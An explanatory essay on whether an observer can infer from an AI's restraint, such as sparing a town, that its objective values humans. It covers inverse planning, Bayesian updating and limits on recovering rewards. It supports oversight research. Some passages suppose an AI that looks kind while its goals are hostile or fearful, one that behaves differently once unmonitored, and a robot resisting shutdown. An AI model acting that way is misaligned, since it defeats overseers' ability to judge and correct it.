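# Inferring from an AI's behaviour whether its objective concerns humans

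## The argument and the terms it uses

An observer can try to learn an AI system's objective by asking the system or by watching what it does. Its answers may be false, so much research infers objectives from choices. Suppose a capable AI could achieve its aim with few resources by a method that harms humans, but it uses a harmless method that takes more. The observer might conclude that the AI's objective gives humans some weight, because otherwise it would have used the method that takes fewer resources.

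An invented case will fix the details. An AI runs a building programme and needs land for computing facilities. Two sites would do. On one stands a town of 2,000 people. The AI can level the town and build there for 60 million dollars, and the residents would die. The other site is empty but far from power and water, and building on it costs 100 million. The AI's instructions do not mention the town. It builds on the empty site. The argument from this choice to the AI's objective has four premises and a conclusion:

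1. An AI indifferent to humans takes the cheapest effective method, whatever that method does to people.
2. A cheaper, destructive method was available, and the AI knew it.
3. The AI chose the harmless method.
4. No other reason explains the choice as well as concern for the residents does.

So the AI's objective probably gives humans some weight.

The argument seems to have no single author. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to a similar argument, which holds that a powerful AI would care about people a tiny bit, enough to leave them alone. The argument above reverses that inference: it starts from the AI leaving people alone and concludes that the AI cares about them.

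The meaning of "cheapest" depends on what counts as a cost. If cost includes everything the AI counts against a method, such as the risk that other humans retaliate, premise 1 is close to a truism and premise 2 is very hard to establish, since nobody outside the AI can see all of those costs. It is more useful to count only what an observer can check, namely land, machines, labour and time. Premise 1 then holds only when nothing else is at stake for the AI, and premise 4 has to cover the other cases.

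With cost understood that way, an experimenter can make premise 2 true by design. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) does this in a farming game in which language models steer tractors past animals. The prompt states how much fuel each option uses: none for driving over a pig, usually 2 units for swerving round it. Hitting a rock uses 10 units, and all nine models avoided the rocks almost every time, so a model that drove over the pig had presumably understood the fuel figures. Outside a game, an observer has to find out what the AI believed, because an AI that never noticed the town site was for sale has not spared anybody.

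An agent's "objective" is whatever its choices aim at. It can be written more precisely as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. This definition does not require a view on whether the agent feels anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of twenty leading models, similarly treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets it set aside the question of consciousness.

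A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to get something else. The AI almost certainly wants the computing facilities instrumentally, for some further purpose. An objective is human-regarding if its value depends on humans or their mental states themselves, so malice counts as well as kindness. An AI is indifferent if its terminal goals give humans no weight, positive or negative. Such an AI may still trade with humans, fear them or need their labour for instrumental reasons.

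### Ends, means and side effects

Suppose the AI had levelled the town and killed its residents. Their deaths would be a side effect of pursuing its objective if the AI wanted flat ground and people happened to live on it. They would be a means if it destroyed the town to frighten neighbouring landowners into selling, and an end if it wanted the deaths for their own sake.

These can be told apart by considering what the AI would do if every resident had left the night before and the machines had flattened empty houses. If the deaths were a side effect, the AI would not try again, because it would have its ground and could start building. If they were a means, it would look for another way to frighten the landowners, and it would stop as soon as they sold for some other reason. If they were the end, it would go after the residents, even if the land were sold. Duff's chapter *Intention, Foresight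 and Responsibility* distinguishes intended effects from side effects in the same way for criminal law. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur, but whether a foreseen side effect occurs makes no difference to its success.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this idea into a formal definition for AI systems. In its simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob intends the payout, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend the loss of the car, because he would still light the fire if Alice were going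 to lose it anyway. The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it could skip any of these steps if the step's result were guaranteed anyway.

The law, however, can treat side effects as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that lawyers since Jeremy Bentham have spoken of "oblique" intent, which covers results that were extremely likely to follow from an action even if the agent did not want them. On that basis, a court could hold that the AI intended the deaths in the town. The narrower sense of intent is the useful one for inferring the AI's objective, because it covers only what the AI would have worked to bring about.

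Moral philosophers know the distinction from the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would forbid causing the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber kills them to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die. The entry also reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they disapprove of it. Observers who judge an AI by its results will therefore be inclined to see hostility in a levelled town, even when a wish for flat ground would fully explain it.

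A harmful side effect also doesn't show that the agent gave the harm no weight. Michael Bratman, in a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, describes a Strategic Bomber who knows that his attack on a munitions plant will kill the children in the school next door. He worries about this a great deal but decides that the military gain outweighs it. An AI that levelled the town might resemble him. Its choice would show that it values sparing a resident at less than 20,000 dollars (40 million saved, divided by 2,000 people), but that value could be zero or 19,000. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that if the two bombers hold different beliefs about what killing children would achieve, the story doesn't rule out that Strategic Bomber would have acted as Terror Bomber did if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. Causing harm as a side effect is therefore poor evidence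 that an agent would refuse to use harm as a means.

An indifferent AI can kill people as a side effect or as a means, but not as an end, because its objective gives their deaths no value in themselves.

The same distinctions apply to sparing people. When the AI builds on the empty site, the residents' survival may be an end for it. It may be a means, because a massacre would provoke the army into attacking the project. Or it may be a side effect, because the AI chose the empty site for its firmer ground and never considered the town. The conclusion requires survival to be an end, and premise 4 is that the other two readings fit the facts less well.

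Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a test. Suppose the residents were certain to come to no harm if the AI built on the town site, say because they had all gladly agreed to move. If the AI would then switch to the cheaper town site, their safety was a reason for its original choice. If it would stay with the empty site, it had some other reason, such as the ground. To test whether the residents' safety was an end or only a means, suppose instead that they would die but no army would ever come. If the AI would then level the town, it had spared them only to protect its project.

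Agents can also act for several reasons at once, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but who would not donate for only one of these reasons. An AI might likewise pay the extra 40 million out of both slight concern and slight fear, in which case neither alone would explain the payment.

### The indifferent AI in the literature

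The standard example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximiser. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines it as an agent that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky first described such an agent on a mailing list, and he chose paperclips because nobody was likely to build a paperclip maximiser and the subject was not emotionally charged. The later name, "squiggle maximizer", comes with a dispute over what the story is meant to show. Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant a machine that ends up with an arbitrary goal although its makers had given it a different one, whereas many readers took the story to be about people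 who give a machine a foolish instruction.

For this agent premise 1 is true almost by definition. Forty million dollars buys a lot of wire, so unless something else threatens paperclip production, the town goes. Arbital sums up the attitude in a well-known line: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The line goes on to observe that a person consists of atoms the AI can put to other uses. (Why people expect indifference to be so destructive in practice is a longer story, and a later section tells it.)

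That remark about atoms is hard to classify using the distinction between means and side effects. In the Alignment Forum entry, humans die as a side effect when the AI consumes the resources they live on. But if the AI takes the atoms in their bodies, the humans themselves are the resource. Strictly, the AI still wants only the atoms, and would accept a way of getting them without killing anyone. But taking the atoms is so closely tied to killing the person that many people would refuse to call the death a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of closeness and reports no clear resolution. The restraint argument doesn't depend on resolving it, because on either description the AI's objective places no value on the deaths.

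Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an earlier, milder version of Premise 1 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. More generally, they argued, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about all the others, and an agent that optimises it may do serious damage for even a tiny advantage at its task. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list every kind of damage the robot might do.

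They meant this as a warning to designers about how an objective affects behaviour. If the objective leaves something out, the agent may wreck it. It does not follow that whatever the agent leaves intact was in the objective, as their proposed remedies show. One remedy penalises any change to the environment. A crude version measures how far the present state has moved from the initial state, so the agent also resists changes that other people make. A better version compares the world with how it would have gone had the agent done nothing. Another remedy has the agent take account of other people's interests, because a side effect everybody likes needs no avoiding.

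A robot might walk round the vase, and an AI might leave the town standing, either because it is penalised for causing change or because it takes account of people's interests. Only the AI that takes account of people's interests has a human-regarding objective. The AI penalised for change would go to extra trouble to avoid flattening even a ghost town.

### Evidence and probability

If every indifferent AI levelled the town, premises 1 and 3 would prove that this AI, which did not, is not indifferent. But premise 1 has exceptions, because some indifferent AIs will leave the town alone through strategic restraint (they expect sparing people to serve some other goal), a penalty on change, or error. The choice of the empty site can therefore only change the probability that the AI is indifferent, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

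In Bayes' rule, the prior is the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Expressed as odds, the posterior equals the prior multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose 1,000 AIs are in the position of the one in the example, and 100 of them have objectives that give humans positive weight while the other 900 are indifferent. (The figures are invented and leave out hostile AIs.) If 80 per cent of the AIs that give humans weight build on the empty site, and 10 per cent of the indifferent ones do, then 80 of the first group and 90 of the second build there. So 47 per cent of the 170 AIs that build there give humans weight. Equivalently, prior odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 8 give posterior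 odds of 8 to 9.

The evidence raises the probability that the AI's objective concerns humans from 10 to 47 per cent, so the AI is still slightly more likely than not to be indifferent to them. The premises alone don't justify the "probably" in the conclusion. That also requires the likelihood ratio to be larger than the prior odds against, which here are 9 to 1.

People disagree widely about the prior. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, in the limit of its capability, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems the objectives their makers intend. A reader who accepts that might set the prior at 1 per cent, and the same choice of site would then raise the probability to only about 7.5 per cent.

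The likelihood ratio is just as open to dispute. If the town has powerful allies, perhaps 60 per cent of indifferent AIs would also leave it standing. The ratio then drops to 1.3, and an observer who began at 10 per cent ends at 13 per cent. To estimate these likelihoods, the observer has to work out what an AI with each objective would do in the circumstances, which is called inverse planning.

The size of the extra cost also matters. If the empty site had cost one dollar more than the town site, almost any minor consideration could have led an indifferent AI to choose it, and the choice would be very weak evidence of concern. An indifferent AI would need a stronger reason to spend an extra 40 million dollars. An AI that cared only a little about the residents would not spend that much for their sake. So if concern was the whole reason for the choice, it was fairly strong, worth at least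 20,000 dollars per resident.

Repeated choices usually add less evidence than the first. If the AI spares nine more towns, an observer can multiply by another likelihood ratio of 8 for each town only if the choices are independent given the AI's objective, and they seldom are. An indifferent AI that spared the first town because it feared the army will spare the other nine for the same reason. Sparing one more town that no army would avenge would be stronger evidence than sparing all nine.

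## Inferring an agent's goals from its choices

The calculation with 1,000 AIs used two invented figures: 80 per cent of the AIs that give humans weight build on the empty site, and 10 per cent of the indifferent ones do. Inverse planning is a way to calculate such figures. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, works out how a roughly rational agent would act under each, and uses Bayes' rule to find which goals the actual behaviour makes more likely.

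*Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) describes a model that infers goals from the movements of two dots, Red and Green, in a maze. Red may want to approach Green or to avoid it. The model represents each goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation. As the path from Red to Green gets longer, the reward falls under "approach" and rises under "avoid". The model then gives each possible move a value: the reward Red can expect from then on, minus a penalty for moving. A move with a high value under "approach" and a low one under "avoid" is evidence that Red wants to approach Green.

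How strong the evidence is depends on the moves Red could have made but did not. Baker and colleagues showed 20 people short animations and asked what each dot was trying to do. When Red headed towards Green although it had an exit behind it, people were confident that it was approaching, presumably because a fleeing dot would have left by the exit. In a maze without that exit, they could not tell. People's answers also changed between animations in which the dots followed identical paths and only the gaps in the walls differed. The planning model predicted these shifts, while a model that relied only on whether the dots were getting closer predicted none. The restraint argument includes Premise 2 for the same reason, since building on the empty site is weak evidence if the AI had no cheaper site to turn down.

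Agents also make mistakes, so the planning step cannot assume that they always take the best option. Most of these models use the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). With two actions, a and b, it gives:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [exp(β × V(a)) + exp(β × V(b))]

V(a) is the value of action a to the agent, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to choosing the better option every time. Each unit by which V(a) exceeds V(b) multiplies the odds of choosing a over b by e^β, or about 7.4 when β is 2. The agent therefore makes mistakes fairly often when they lose little value, and rarely when they lose a lot. Researchers call such an agent "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann-rational".

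### Concern for another agent as part of the reward

The dots in those mazes cared only about distance. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, let one agent care about whether another gets what it wants. Its reward is:

reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of its own action)

ρ is the weight the agent gives to the other agent's reward, relative to its own costs. The agent helps if ρ is positive and hinders if it is negative. If ρ is zero, the agent considers only its own costs. If human welfare replaces the other agent's reward, the formula describes an AI's concern for people, and an indifferent AI has ρ = 0.

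Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 24 scenarios in a maze that contained a flower, a tree and, in half the scenarios, a boulder. A Small agent wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, but about 40 per cent of its moves failed. A Large agent, which could push both the boulder and the Small agent, wanted to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the Small agent or hinder it. Each scenario yielded four clips, three of which ended early, for a total of 96. Twenty adults watched the clips, chose a goal for each agent and rated their confidence. The model started with the Large agent's four possible goals equally likely, used a β of 2, and subtracted 1 from an agent's reward for each step and 0.1 for staying put.

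Its rival was a model based on ten visual cues, such as how far the Large agent had just moved and how close it was to the Small one. Ullman and colleagues fitted the weights of these cues to the participants' own answers. Across all goals the correlation with human judgments was 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues, which looks like a narrow win. The breakdown by goal is more telling:

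| Goal of the Large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The visual-cue model was better than inverse planning at identifying an agent that wanted an object, and the two were equally good at separating object goals from social ones. But the cue model failed at telling helping from hindering, where its correlation with people's judgments was 0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning. In many clips where people were sure of the answer, it rated helping and hindering about equally likely. It also transferred badly to new scenarios, with a correlation of only 0.42 on scenarios with a boulder after training on those without one, and 0.36 the other way round. Pushing another agent towards a flower, moving a boulder out of its way and stepping aside look different, but each can be help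 because it makes the other agent more likely to reach its goal.

People's judgments sometimes differed from the planning model's. In one scenario, the Small agent is nearly at the flower when the Large agent comes up from below, pushes it one step closer and then goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because the Small agent would probably have got there anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Someone watching an AI might just as readily see kindness in an act that would not count as kind once its effort was weighed against its benefit.

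These correlations measure agreement with human judgment, which may be wrong. The experiment supports the claim that adults infer concern by something like inverse planning. The experimenters also told participants that both agents knew the maze's whole layout, which is help that an observer of an AI lacks.

Psychologists have argued about whether infants do the same. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) recounts the dispute. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom found that infants of 6 and 10 months tended to reach for a puppet that had bumped a climber up a hill rather than one that had bumped it down. Critics replied that the infants merely liked whichever puppet was associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin's later experiments tested bouncing against social cues and found that the preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal.

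The more recent *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) contrasts two conclusions an infant could draw about a helper: that it is kind in general, or that it cares about the particular character it helped. An AI's decision to spare a town is ambiguous in the same way. Its ρ might apply to those 2,000 residents, perhaps because its operators live among them, and not to humans in general.

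### A worked example

The formula now gives the likelihoods for the AI that needs a site. Suppose the destructive method costs 1 and lowers human welfare by 10, while the careful method costs 3 and harms nobody. (One unit of cost is 20 million dollars, so the difference is the 40 million of the town example.) The value of a method to the AI is ρ × the change in human welfare, minus the cost. Let β be 2, as in *Help or Hinder*.

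The destructive method is worth −1 to an indifferent AI, and the careful method is worth −3. Multiplying the gap of 2 by β = 2 gives odds of e^4, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the destructive method, so the indifferent AI chooses the careful method 1.8 per cent of the time. The destructive method is worth −11 to an AI with ρ = 1, which therefore chooses it about once in nine million choices.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.018, or about 56. An observer might start with a probability of 1 per cent that the AI has ρ = 1 and 99 per cent that it is indifferent. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 56 gives 56 to 99. A single careful choice thus raises the probability that ρ = 1 from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent, though indifference remains more likely.

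| ρ | Value of the destructive method | Value of the careful method | Chance of choosing the careful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | −2 | −3 | 12% |
| 0.2 | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −4 | −3 | 88% |
| 1 | −11 | −3 | almost 100% |

The AI with ρ = 0.1 gives some weight to harming people, but it still chooses destruction about 88 per cent of the time, because the harm reduces its reward by only 1 unit and avoiding the harm reduces it by 2. The two reductions are equal at ρ = 0.2, which corresponds to the 20,000 dollars per resident calculated earlier in the town example.

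A destructive choice is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI is indifferent or only slightly concerned. Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 90 per cent to ρ = 0, 9 per cent to ρ = 0.1 and 1 per cent to ρ = 1. If the AI chooses the careful method, these become 44, 29 and 27 per cent, so the probability of some concern rises from 10 to 56 per cent. If the AI destroys the town, the probability of some concern falls only to 8 per cent, and a little over half of that fall comes from ruling out ρ = 1. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a general version of this calculation, which spreads probability over a space of reward functions instead of three values of ρ.

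All of these results are sensitive to β. If β is 1, an indifferent AI chooses the careful method by mistake 12 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 8, and a prior of 1 per cent gives a posterior of only 8 per cent. If β is 3, the ratio is about 400 and the posterior is 80 per cent. Two observers who agree about the costs, the harm and the prior can reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how competent the AI is.

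### Many rewards for one behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward function and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified its central difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits an agent that levels the town as well as one that spares it.

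Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Both rules are sensible, but they are the researcher's assumptions, and no amount of observed behaviour would justify them.

Under the softmax rule, an agent with zero reward would choose at random, so a consistent pattern of choices is evidence against a zero reward. Other ambiguities remain. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a softmax policy depends only on the differences between the values of the available actions. An AI that valued both building methods 5 units more highly would therefore behave the same way. This doesn't affect the restraint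 argument, because concern for humans shows up in the difference between the values of the two methods.

When actions have delayed consequences, AIs with different goals can make the same choices. Suppose two AIs both spare a town. One would lose 10 units of reward upon killing the residents. The other would lose nothing at that point, but would lose 10 units one step later, when the army attacks its project. If killing the residents always brings the army, the two AIs make the same choices in every situation, although only the first gives the residents any weight.

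This is an instance of a general result. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let h be any function that gives a number to each state. Then the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay. The agent collects a bonus or a penalty on entering a state and hands it back on leaving, so the additions cancel out along any path. Set γ to 1, and let h be −10 in the state where the army attacks and 0 in every other. The formula then turns the frightened AI's reward into the caring AI's.

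Researchers call this change to the reward "potential-based shaping". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that in a fixed environment the ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are. Even after seeing a thousand towns spared, an observer could not tell the two AIs apart if the army was always ready to march.

The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that an observer can recover an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by watching the agent in two environments whose actions have sufficiently different consequences. For the two AIs, the second environment would be one where no army ever comes, so the proof supports the previous section's test for ends and means. But the proof assumes that the agent knows how each environment works. The test could fail if an AI wrongly expected the army to come,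 because it would still spare people out of fear.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

So far we have assumed that the agent is at least roughly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

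Every reward function fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns a reward function into behaviour). The proof takes one line, because some planner produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Further observation does not help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

The softmax rule provides a small example of the theorem. Its choice probabilities depend only on the product β × V, so reversing the signs of both β and V leaves them unchanged. The AI with ρ = 1 and β = 2 values the destructive method at −11 and the careful one at −3. A second AI, which wants people dead and money wasted, values them at +11 and +3, but its β is −2, so it tends to choose whatever it values least. It therefore chooses the careful method with exactly the same probability as the first AI, and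 looks kind even though its goals are hostile.

A single false belief can have the same effect as getting everything backwards. Suppose a hostile AI (ρ = −1) plans soundly, but its map shows the town on the wrong site, so it believes the more expensive site is the inhabited one. Building there is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to it, and building on the other site is worth −1. The gap of 8 units is the same as for the AI with ρ = 1 and a correct map, so at β = 2 the hostile AI also picks the empty site almost every time. Both AIs are equally likely to make this choice, so an observer who sees only the choice has to rely on priors to tell them apart. The AI's next actions might help, since a hostile AI that discovered its mistake would go looking for the residents.

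Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. She calls his bet rather than folding. She may want money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Her call is consistent with both objectives, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

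### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not pick out the right pair of planner and reward. This answers the objection that an observer should reject the explanation that the agent is hostile but incompetent because it is needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

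Three absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour are about as short as any. In the first, the agent has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that outputs its actual behaviour. In the second, the agent wants at each moment to do exactly what it does, and does it. In the third, the agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always fails. Any explanation of the agent, run as a program, outputs the agent's behaviour, so a description of the behaviour alone need not be much longer than the shortest explanation. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a few extra instructions, so its length is within a small constant of the shortest explanation's.

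Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns even a sensible explanation of an AI's behaviour into one with the opposite goal and nearly the same length. An observer who prefers short explanations therefore has no reason to call the AI kind instead of hostile and inept. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures of simplicity that count running time as well as length, and found that much the same tricks work there.

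The result holds only relative to a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express the few basic operations briefly, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann also claim, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of a human being is longer than the absurd ones, because human biases are many and specific. In one experiment, the irrelevant digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of that effect for chocolate and for wine.

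An AI may be easier to describe. If an AI maximised paperclips almost without error, "it maximises paperclips" might be among the shortest accounts of its behaviour, and a preference for simpler accounts would at least not count against the true one. That preference would still not single out the true account, because the sign-reversed account is only two minus signs longer.

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what sensible behaviour looks like, which they did not get from observation alone. An observer who makes the restraint argument relies on them too, mostly in taking for granted in premise 1 that an indifferent AI would recognise the method that takes the least effort and use it.

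### Assumptions that restore the inference

The weakest useful assumption is that the AI succeeds at its aims more often than it fails, which in the softmax rule means that β is positive. This rules out an AI that consistently acts against its own aims. Few people would object to the assumption for a system that plans a building programme and finishes it, since it would be a strange coincidence if the AI wanted the programme to fail and all its errors happened to advance it.

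The observer also needs a rough value for β, because errors in choosing can look like concern. An AI with ρ = 0.1 and β = 2 chooses the careful method 12 per cent of the time, and so does an indifferent AI with β = 1. Even a million observations of this choice would not distinguish them, but observing a choice that affects nobody would. If each AI chooses between two empty sites, again at costs of 1 and 3, the AI with β = 1 still picks the more expensive site 12 per cent of the time, while the one with β = 2 does so only 1.8 per cent of the time. The rocks in *HarvestBench* provide a similar check. Such checks assume that the AI is about as competent in decisions that involve people as in decisions that do not.

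An observer who knows β can learn from an agent's mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved results about agents that are still learning. For one kind of learner, the average shortfall per step from the best policy shrinks to zero. The observer can work out this learner's best action by assuming that its latest action is the best, but cannot in general recover how much better that action is than the rest. Another kind of learner converges on the softmax rule with a known β. The observer can recover this learner's reward itself by counting how often it takes each action and working backwards through the rule, provided that the rewards have a fixed sum.

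The difference affects how precisely an observer can estimate the strength of an AI's concern. If a flawless optimiser spares the town, its ρ is at least 0.2, but it could be 0.3 or 3. If an AI follows the softmax rule with β = 2 and spares the town 88 times in 100, its ρ is about 0.3. The second estimate is more precise only because the observer assumed the exact form of the AI's errors.

That assumption can fail badly when errors are systematic. Softmax errors are independent, so under the rule a second spared town multiplies the odds by 56 again and raises the posterior from 36 to 97 per cent. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of indifferent AIs have some fault, such as a wrong map, that makes them choose the careful method every time. The likelihood ratio for the first town then drops to about 15, and the posterior to 13 per cent. Ten spared towns raise the posterior only to 17 per cent,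 because the faulty AIs spare all ten. The combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20, which is 1 divided by the share of faulty AIs, however many towns the AI spares.

One way to deal with this is to list the likely faults along with the likely goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and discounting the near future too steeply. Evans and colleagues also showed that a model that allows only for random errors gives wrong results when people repeat the same mistake. The method helps as long as the actual fault is on the list, which is hard to ensure for AI systems because their faults may not resemble human ones.

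The AI's beliefs are the remaining unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well an observer can predict an AI by assuming that it is "grounded", which means that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They construct two models of the world that agree on everything the observer has seen but disagree about patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. For these patients, the first treatment succeeds with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 in one model, while in the other the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, which makes the first treatment better. The observer cannot tell which model guides the AI,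 and so cannot predict which treatment it will prescribe.

Data from several environments narrow the range of possible models, and Bellot and colleagues derive exact bounds for some kinds of change. If the AI learns only that something has changed, and nobody knows what it believes the change is, its earlier behaviour does not rule out any later decision. An AI that spared towns while humans could monitor it may well believe that much has changed once they no longer can.

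Bellot and colleagues also consider how much harm an AI expects its own decisions to cause. They say in their introduction that this cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, but one of their theorems gives upper and lower bounds on it for a grounded AI. The two statements are compatible if they mean that behaviour never determines the exact amount. Even a bound would be useful for premise 2, which requires that the AI knew what the cheaper method would do. But the theorem bounds harm as measured by the AI's own utility, and the observer must already know that utility.

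Most of the strong results infer one thing about an agent by assuming another. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes Richens and Everitt's theorem that an observer can recover an agent's causal model of its environment from its choices under many changed conditions. The theorem takes the agent's utility as given. The restraint argument instead infers the AI's utility by assuming that it knew the facts. An observer can use knowledge of the goal to recover beliefs, or knowledge of beliefs to learn about the goal, but cannot infer both from behaviour alone.

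Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can infer nothing about an AI's decisions in a new environment if the AI's true utility may be unrelated to the one the observer has in mind. The observer can still infer something if the two usually agree. For example, they assume that a patient who is healthy by the observer's measure is also healthy by the AI's measure at least 90 per cent of the time. The bounds are then only slightly looser than they would be with perfect agreement.

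When humans and an AI respond to each other, an observer may be unable to recover the AI's full reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that exact recovery can be impossible when the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies. Its goal is instead a reward function that approximately predicts how the player would respond to other strategies. That would be enough for many purposes. For example, an observer who could predict that an AI would spare people no matter what those people did might not need to know the AI's reasons.

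Looking inside the AI is another source of evidence. In the poker story, Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Anyone who could read the program could tell whether she was acting out of love or for money. Looking inside the AI with the wrong map would reveal where it thought the town was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach, assessing an agent's behaviour against both the facts and the agent's own representation of its surroundings.

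Reading a program also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their example works only if a variable labelled as Bob's behaviour actually represents Bob's behaviour, and nobody labels the parts of a brain. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that similar problems arise for AI systems, since probes of a model's internal states depend on what those states mean, and behavioural measures depend on how the researcher has defined goals and agents. Both methods also assume that a researcher can list the possible goals in advance, which is the first step of inverse planning. If an AI's actual goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability among the listed goals.

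## What can be learned from things an agent leaves unharmed

The inferences so far relied on someone watching the AI choose. An observer who arrives later may see only that the facilities are running on one site and the town still stands on the other. Whether the standing town is evidence about the AI's objective depends on premise 2, that a destructive method needing fewer resources was available and the AI knew it. Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a machine infers what people care about from what they have left undamaged.

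*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The robot has never watched Alice do anything, but it can see that the vase is unbroken even though she has been moving about the room for some time. Relatively few of the ways she could have moved would have left the vase intact, so she probably took care not to break it, and the robot should do the same.

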